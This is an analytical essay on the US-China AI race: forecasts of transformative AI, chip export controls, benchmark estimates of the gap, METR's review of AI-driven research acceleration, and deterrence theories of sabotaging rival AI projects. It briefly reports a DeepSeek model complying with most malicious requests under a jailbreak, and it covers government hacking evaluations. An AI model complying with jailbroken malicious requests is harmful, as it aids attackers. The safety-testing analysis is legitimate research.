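Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder version of the argument in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work of human experts) around 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and thought a century of military progress might then take less than a decade. He compared a lead of one to three years to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it lost 292 troops and destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He thought the leading country might be able to locate an opponent's submarines and disarm it. During the supposed window of vulnerability, submarines had been the main reason to doubt that a first strike could succeed.

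Aschenbrenner supported chip controls but did not expect them to be enough. He thought China had a good chance of making adequate chips in large numbers and could build power plants faster than the United States. His most urgent fear was theft, and he wanted American companies to secure their labs before the key algorithms leaked, which he expected within 12 to 24 months. He also argued that a lead of about two years would let the United States slow down at dangerous moments and then offer China a deal, whereas a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety.

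Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay on export controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek came close to the best American models at lower cost. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the main passages. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought making it would take millions of chips. He argued that if China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. The post objects that China could steal the first models almost at once. A commenter replied that even then China would probably lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

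| | Published | Powerful AI expected | Lead sought | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Around 2027 | About two years | Protect labs from theft |
| Amodei | January 2025 | 2026–2027 | Sole possession, at least for a time | Chip controls |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | By 2028 | 12–24 months | Chip controls, action against distillation |

The three forecasts do not describe exactly the same technology, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

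### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He asked why the date had moved from 2026 to 2028. He described artificial general intelligence as "always two years away from being two years away", and wrote that people had consistently told him it was two years off since he began working on AI governance in 2017.

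Anthropic's own date may have moved by a year and a half, from the middle of Amodei's range to the middle of 2028. Sixteen months passed between the two publications, so on this reading the deadline moved later about as fast as time passed. But Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to have arrived in 2028, which is compatible with an arrival in late 2027, within Amodei's range. None of the three dates in the table had passed by December 2026. Ding's longer record of failed predictions is a reason to distrust such forecasts in general, though it includes other people's forecasts as well as Anthropic's.

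A forecast can also predict the right development too early. The Soviet Union eventually built missiles about as accurate as American analysts had feared, but years later than they had expected. The delay mattered because the United States had to choose its remedies in the meantime.

The main counterargument to Ding is that this deadline may be real because AI now contributes to AI research. One ChinAI reader commented that Ding was dismissive of this possibility except in one sentence, where he granted that AI might differ from earlier technologies if it sped up its own development. Ding then cited an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and they had to reorganize their jobs around designing its environment and checking its output. Ding concluded that whole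 economies and armies would need a long time to make such adjustments. His book on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, found that they took decades to spread.

The experiment is better evidence that organizations change slowly than that AI improves slowly. To speed up its research, an AI company has to reorganize only itself, and in Ding's own example AI wrote all the code. So the disagreement depends partly on where the danger comes from. A model that finds software flaws can be useful to an attacker as soon as it exists, even if most of the economy has not adapted to it. If the danger instead comes from a general shift in economic and military power, the history Ding cites is more relevant, and the United States has more time.

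Ding also objected that Anthropic offers only two futures. The paper pairs tighter controls with a large American lead, and inaction with a small one. It leaves out a future in which the controls fail to widen the gap because China finds other chips or better methods, and one in which the United States pulls ahead without new controls because its companies have more chips and money. A policymaker would have to compare all four to judge how much the controls contribute.

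American and Chinese AI are also less separate than the scenarios suggest. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Ding thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian rule will spread abroad if China keeps pace in AI, and compares that reasoning to the old belief that the internet would bring democracy.

His third objection is that a large American lead may not be safer. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will release models too early and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. It also cites a test by a US government center in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest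 that Chinese labs were less careful, but they do not show that American companies would become more careful if they were further ahead, since those companies would still be racing each other.

Ding's evidence is also indirect. He quotes a theoretical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors makes things worse when capability is low but better when it is higher, provided each team keeps its progress secret. The result concerns the number of teams, not how far ahead the leader is. ChinAI presents the point as an assumption that researchers should examine more closely, and this evidence supports little more than that.

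### Do chip controls help more than they cost?

The fifth premise also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Chip controls might hold China back for several years but lead it to build a chip industry that the United States cannot restrict. If transformative AI is two years away, the controls may still be worthwhile. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the controls would help the United States less and harm it more, because China would have its own chips by then.

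Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had raised a more immediate concern, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same DeepSeek models. According to McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, he thought their efficiency was in line with existing trends.

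In 2026 Anthropic added that researchers need compute to discover more efficient methods, so a shortage slows that work too. It also pointed out that China began investing heavily in chips years before the controls. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the controls caused China's chip effort, though the controls may still have given Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

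Anthropic's best evidence comes from Chinese executives, who say the chip shortage is a main constraint on their work. One called the effect of supplying the restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. These comments seem to conflict with claims by Chinese officials and state media that the controls are futile. The executives' comments show that the controls hurt, but not that tighter controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

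Ding also argued that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on AI safety, especially if the United States and China one day wanted to verify an agreement through devices built into the chips. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Nitze and Warnke had disagreed in much the same way about whether new American weapons would help arms control.

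### What the United States has done

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on advanced chip exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces the controls to October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses for advanced chips around the world, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Later it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line.

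In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed one of the loopholes that Anthropic had described in May. Until then the controls had mainly covered the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips abroad to train its models. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

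The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

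In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Unlike Anthropic, the agency did not cite a deadline to justify the rule, and an official can support its aim without believing that 2026 is unusually important.

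Congress was considering three further measures in early December. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that they were to become part of the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

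- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also addresses remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines to China, give partner countries 150 days to adopt similar controls, and require American permission to service restricted machines.

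If the ban on Blackwell sales took effect around the new year and lasted the minimum period, it would expire in mid-2028. The controls would matter most around then if Anthropic's forecast is right, but Ding's forecast implies that it would be far too early to tell whether they had worked.

### How Beijing describes the competition

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of an AI race with a winner. In June 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, as saying the two countries should be in "a race of catching up with one another" and urging the United States not to draw an iron curtain around AI. In August, after news that Washington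 planned to tell its AI partners not to join competing initiatives, another spokesperson opposed "camp-based confrontation", according to People's Daily Online's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). None of the three officials described a limited period in which China had to act.

A government short of chips has good reason to talk this way, whatever it believes in private. Anthropic cites Chinese military strategists who see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the release of Mythos Preview, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The strategists were describing an opportunity and the analyst a vulnerability, but none of them speaks for China's leadership or gives a date. In 1981, Colin Gray noted the same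 lack of evidence about Soviet leaders.

The controls in force by September 2026 did not prevent talks. Xie said that during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that month, the two governments held what he called their first AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The November rule put some strain on this cooperation. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said it departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An assessment of the controls' drawbacks should include that response, which Anthropic's scenarios leave out.

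### Who benefits from the arguments

The Air Force stressed the vulnerability of the Minuteman silos partly to win support for the MX, and commercial interests are just as evident in the AI debate. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and loses business if they can copy its models through distillation. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad, which would help it find customers. The Decoder notes that the company published its paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Ding adds that several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and that other experts who might criticize the paper hope to join them.

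Ding also has a stake, though a smaller one. His academic work argues that technologies like AI spread slowly and that China is worse than the United States at adopting them, so a sudden Chinese breakthrough would count against the arguments in his book and newsletter.

Nvidia uses the language of winning to support a different policy. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America "must win the global AI competition". The first principle in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, which Nvidia sells. He accepted that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had lobbied the administration in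 September to remove or soften the chip provisions of the defense bill. According to Faisal, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

At the same hearing, Huang conceded that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips "are being smuggled" into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Anthropic had made the same claim in May, but it had an obvious interest in doing so. The claim is more credible from Huang because it gave the senators another reason to restrict his company's sales.

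The government is not a neutral judge of these claims either. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang in November 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later. The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Trump later told CNBC he had felt strongly that Huang should come back. During those 11 days, his Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access to Nvidia's chips.

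## Measurements of the AI gap between the United States and China

Supporters and opponents of tighter chip controls both rely on estimates of how far American AI is ahead of China's. The estimates published in 2026 range from near parity to a lead of about eight months. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers chose different models and tests and converted scores into time in different ways.

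### Turning test scores into months

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They measure the gap in months by finding how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023. In its data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

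CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure in May 2026 for a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 75 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

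The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. DeepSeek had published its own results on tests it had selected. On those, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Some of CAISI's individual results show how the choice of test can produce either answer:

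| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Computer security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The mathematics contest, on which DeepSeek's V4 showed no lag, is too easy to separate good models from the best ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model overall, scored 93 percent on it. On the science questions, V4 almost matched Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of about two months. V4 was well behind Opus 4.6 on the last three tests, so the lag must be longer than that.

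CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on it. The estimate still depends on CAISI's decision to weight five subjects equally. Giving mathematics more weight would have made the estimated lag shorter.

American models also come out at intervals, so there may be none with the same score as a given Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, points out that measuring the lag from the next weaker American model overstates it, while measuring from the next stronger one understates it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which DeepSeek V4 scored between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released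 that November. DeepSeek V4 came out around April 2026, so it lagged by about eight months measured from GPT-5, or about five measured from Claude Opus 4.5.

Fitting a trend line avoids this choice but can give a different answer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that the open models were behind by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right if the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026.

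Stanford University's AI Index measures the gap as a difference in performance. According to Caixin Global (2026), the index put the best American models 2.7 percent ahead in April 2026 and concluded that the gap had largely closed. A small percentage lead can still represent many months of work, especially on a test where every good model scores above 90.

### Compute and adoption

The American lead in compute is much larger. Huawei will produce an estimated 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This estimate omits the chips that Google and Amazon design, which add to the American lead, and the American chips that Chinese companies have bought or rented, which reduce it. Anthropic expects China's chipmakers to stay far behind because they lack the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips and cannot make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

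A country with far more compute does not necessarily have far better models. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145 on the index in late 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-5 took about 16 times as many and scored 150, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as many and scored 147. At 14 points a year, these leads amount to about four months and two months. Epoch calls its compute estimates for the two American models speculative, but even large errors would leave a much wider gap in compute than in scores. Either the extra compute brought small gains, or Moonshot made up for having less with better methods or distillation.

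Adoption, meaning how widely companies and governments use AI, is harder to measure. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use sooner. Jeffrey Ding thinks this is unlikely, noting in ChinAI that the share of businesses using cloud computing in China is half the American share. Price may work in China's favor, since businesses with simple tasks, such as sorting invoices, may not mind using a model that is eight months behind. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability and found that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests.

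### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The company claimed that K3 was on par with leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) said the model had narrowed the American lead and showed the limits of chip controls.

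Government testers found a larger gap in hacking ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The models also attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

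K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven of ten. If K3's true chance is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would help less against a real company, whose staff might notice the early failures. The simulated network had no defenders and a path deliberately left open.

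K3 may also be better at well-known tests than at new tasks. Egypt Independent reported that many developers of open models have tuned them to benchmarks in the past. It also quoted Michael Kratsios, a White House official, who said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Moonshot denied this. China's commerce ministry has rejected such accusations as baseless, in a statement translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, which leaves little time to copy a model, although copying can also shorten that interval.

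When Chinese labs use distillation, training their models on an American model's answers, the measured lag shows how quickly they can follow American labs. They might be much slower without an American model to learn from. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, other developers can learn from that developer's model. The American company's computers also generate the training data, which saves Chinese compute for other work. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that distillation was spreading and could weaken the chip controls.

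Published comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger than the tests show. Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons based on open models may understate the capabilities of Chinese models.

### From better models to military power

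A lead on tests becomes a military advantage only when armed forces or spies can use it. Drawing on evidence from more than ten general-purpose technologies, Ding found that they spread over decades, and he saw the same slow pace when armies adopted electricity. Electricity changed armies mostly through communication, transport and logistics, and much less through new weapons. On this evidence, a lead of eight months would have little effect on the balance of power, since the follower could catch up long before either army had reorganized.

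Anthropic's claim that governments can field new AI capabilities within weeks relies on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Jamestown found that Chinese researchers, many of them tied to the military and the defense industry, were using or proposing to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. This is good evidence of interest, but a proposal in a research paper may be years away from a working system.

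The case for rapid spread is strongest for hacking, because an attacker needs no new factories or vehicles. Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3 within 11 days of its release, and K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from attempting attacks. Import AI describes British tests in which recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. New hacking abilities therefore seem to pass from the leading companies to the public within months, and people can use them within days of getting the model.

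But if a rival can get the same tool within half a year, the leader has little time to exploit it. These tools also help defenders, and Ding doubts that they will help attackers more. A short lead could still matter if the leader used it to plant lasting access in a rival's networks, or to repair its own before the rival could attack.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The American lead could grow if AI is speeding up AI research and American companies have the best AI for that research. Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge this mostly from public models and company statements. On November 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the results of an investigation inside the company.

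Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

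METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

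Readers cannot fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities research. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

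The acceleration is also less obvious from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the old pace, though the internal models make that explanation hard to sustain. Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR also thought that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025.

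If METR is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than the overall doubling suggests. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
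2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling it takes nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

Cotra's range for the second step is four to nine times, and allowing for the third step gives roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation depends heavily on how much compute matters relative to labor.

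### Does the lead widen itself?

METR measured the speed of one American company, so its results do not show whether China is falling further behind. Chinese labs can also use AI in their research, including American models when they can get access to them.

Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points in one year and 28 in the next, and Chinese labs follow the same path seven months later. They remain seven months behind, but because progress is accelerating, the gap in ability grows from about 8 points to about 16. The lag itself would grow only if the leader had an advantage that the follower lacked when it reached the same stage, such as more compute for experiments or better unreleased models to do the research.

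A lead in missile accuracy did not compound. An accurate missile did not help engineers design the next one, and beyond a certain point more accuracy was of little use against a silo. A warhead with a CEP of 125 meters was already almost certain to destroy a Minuteman silo if it arrived, so a country that reached 125 meters ten years late posed almost the same threat as one that had moved on to 60. If AI progress compounds without such a limit, a follower might never catch up, and there would be only a limited time to prevent such a lead.

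AI may have limits as well. Experiments take time and chips, and a model that can already break into every weakly defended network gains little against those networks by improving. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In response to METR's results, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Before that update, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

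Published tests do not yet show a self-reinforcing lead. On hacking tests, open models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026. On Epoch's general index, their lag grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Neither comparison includes unreleased models, so both could miss a growing gap between the best systems on each side.

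Better evidence would come from giving the same private tests to both countries' best internal models every few months. If a lead were widening itself, the tests would show the follower falling more months behind, and other evidence would show AI speeding up the leader's research more than the follower's. METR saw part of this evidence at one American company, but no one has published a comparable study of a Chinese lab. Leading companies also have a reason to keep such data secret, since it could help others catch up.

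The November 2026 American rule on rented chips is a less direct test. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, writes that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may have to wait until early 2027 or later.

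Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag. Suppose each new model is four months behind on the day it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model appears, and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, it grows from four to 16 and averages ten. The restriction would then add three months to Moonshot's average lag, and more if a shortage of chips also made each new model worse. Other Chinese labs might release stronger models in the meantime, so the national gap could grow by less. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would require a much larger slowdown across the whole Chinese industry.

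## Analyses of whether a state would attack or sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead for good could try to stop the rival instead of trying to catch up. It would act before its window of vulnerability opened, because it might be too late once the rival had superintelligence. American models were several months ahead in 2026, so China seems more likely to face this choice. But much of the published analysis comes from the United States. Some analysts there warn that an American race for superintelligence could provoke an attack, and some ask when the United States should consider attacking.

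### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of how great powers would respond to such a race. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the central claim as being that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will stop the rival by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They considered sabotage relatively easy and thought the leading AI powers were already in this situation.

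The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to find out how far the rival had got, and might then secretly interfere with the project. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centers, and finally bomb the data centers or their power supply.

The purpose is deterrence. A government that expects its rivals to wreck any attempt at superintelligence has little reason to make one. For this to work, several things have to be true:

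- The rivals can see that a project exists and roughly how close it is to success.
- They can tell an attempt to dominate them from ordinary commercial work.
- They can do enough damage to stop the project without starting a ruinous war.
- The government behind the project knows all this and would rather stop than take the risk.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people and be less likely to start a wider war.

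MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests, because it depends on AI projects that cannot survive an attack, while mutual assured destruction depends on weapons that can survive one and punish the attacker. Almost everyone in the missile debate treated vulnerability as a danger, but under MAIM the vulnerability of data centers is supposed to keep the peace. A country that hardened or hid its data centers to protect them from thieves and terrorists would weaken the deterrent, and its rivals might conclude that it was racing.

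Secret sabotage also deters poorly. If a company's training run fails and its engineers blame their own software, the project is delayed, but the company's government doesn't learn that another state can sabotage it. To deter a rival, a state has to reveal what it can do, which helps the rival fix the weakness.

### Why a data center is a different target from a silo

A state planning to attack a rival's AI project would know less about its target than American analysts knew about Soviet missile silos in the 1970s. Those analysts could count the silos from satellite photographs, knew what they were for, and could assume that a missile destroyed in its silo was permanently lost, but they still misjudged the missiles' accuracy by a wide margin.

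A state can see a rival's large data centers from above, but not the progress made inside them. METR needed weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, to judge how fast its models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would have to make that judgment without cooperation. It could estimate the project's compute, but compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. A state that misjudged the rival's progress could attack too early and start a conflict over a project that might never have succeeded, or attack too late, when the rival already had superintelligence.

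Computing is also easy to disperse. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, points out in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs only compute, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. For example, a project might use twelve data centers of equal size, and an attacker who has found all of them might have a 70 percent chance of disabling each one. The attack would stop the project 88 percent of the time if the project needs six data centers to continue, but only 25 percent of the time if better methods reduce that number to three.

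The model is harder still to destroy. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file that its owner can copy to other sites. Bombing a data center destroys the chips that run the model but leaves copies stored elsewhere. The attacker mostly gains time, and how much depends on how quickly the victim can replace the chips. An attack on China's nuclear plants in 1964 would also only have gained time, but China could not have copied a uranium plant as quickly as a developer can copy weights.

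A defender of MAIM can answer that the largest training runs still need enormous data centers, and that a one-year delay could matter a great deal if AI is improving quickly. This is a good argument against simple forms of dispersal, but it makes the theory depend on how developers train AI, which could change within a few years.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence are correct, the race would defeat its own purpose.

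The main assumption is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would require AI to improve very suddenly, because other countries could keep pace with gradual improvement or interfere with it. AI would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, since otherwise a nuclear power could threaten to destroy the winner's cities. The other assumption is that governments understand this and care most about survival.

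If both assumptions hold, every nuclear power has to regard a rival's project as a threat to its existence and may attack it. A country could race without a serious risk of war only under one of these conditions:

1. **Its rivals have not noticed the importance of superintelligence.** But in that case they are not racing, and there is no one to beat.
2. **It can hide its progress.** Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely, because a project would reveal itself through its energy use, construction, suppliers and staff.
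3. **Its rivals think they may win.** The race would then be so close that the leader could not afford to slow down for safety.

A state loses its lead if spies can steal its research, but preventing theft gives the rival a stronger reason to attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to secure their labs so that China could not catch up by stealing. By the reasoning above, better security would also increase the danger of war.

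American advocates have given rivals some reason for alarm. Katzke and Futerman quote an essay in which Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the period of American dominance after the Cold War. A Chinese official who took this literally would expect China to be permanently at America's mercy.

### From a motive to an attack

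The argument shows that a losing state would have a motive to attack. Whether it would act on that motive depends on three probabilities that the assumptions do not supply. Let q be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if no one interferes, r the chance that an attack prevents this, and w the chance that the attack leads to a ruinous war. A state that considers domination and ruinous war equally bad does better to attack if

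q > w + (1 − w)(1 − r)q

The left side of the formula is the state's risk of disaster if it waits, and the right side is its risk if it attacks. The formula is similar to Powell's condition for preventive war, but simpler.

| Chance that the attack works | Chance that it leads to ruinous war | Attack if the rival's chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% |
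| 20% | 30% | 68% |

If the rival is certain to succeed, attacking is better however poor the odds, because the state has nothing to lose. Katzke and Futerman have this case in mind, and their argument holds for it. But a real government would be unsure whether superintelligence was possible, whether the rival was close to it, and whether the advantage would be decisive. If each of these has an independent 50 percent chance of being true, q is only about 12 percent, and waiting is better at any of the odds in the table.

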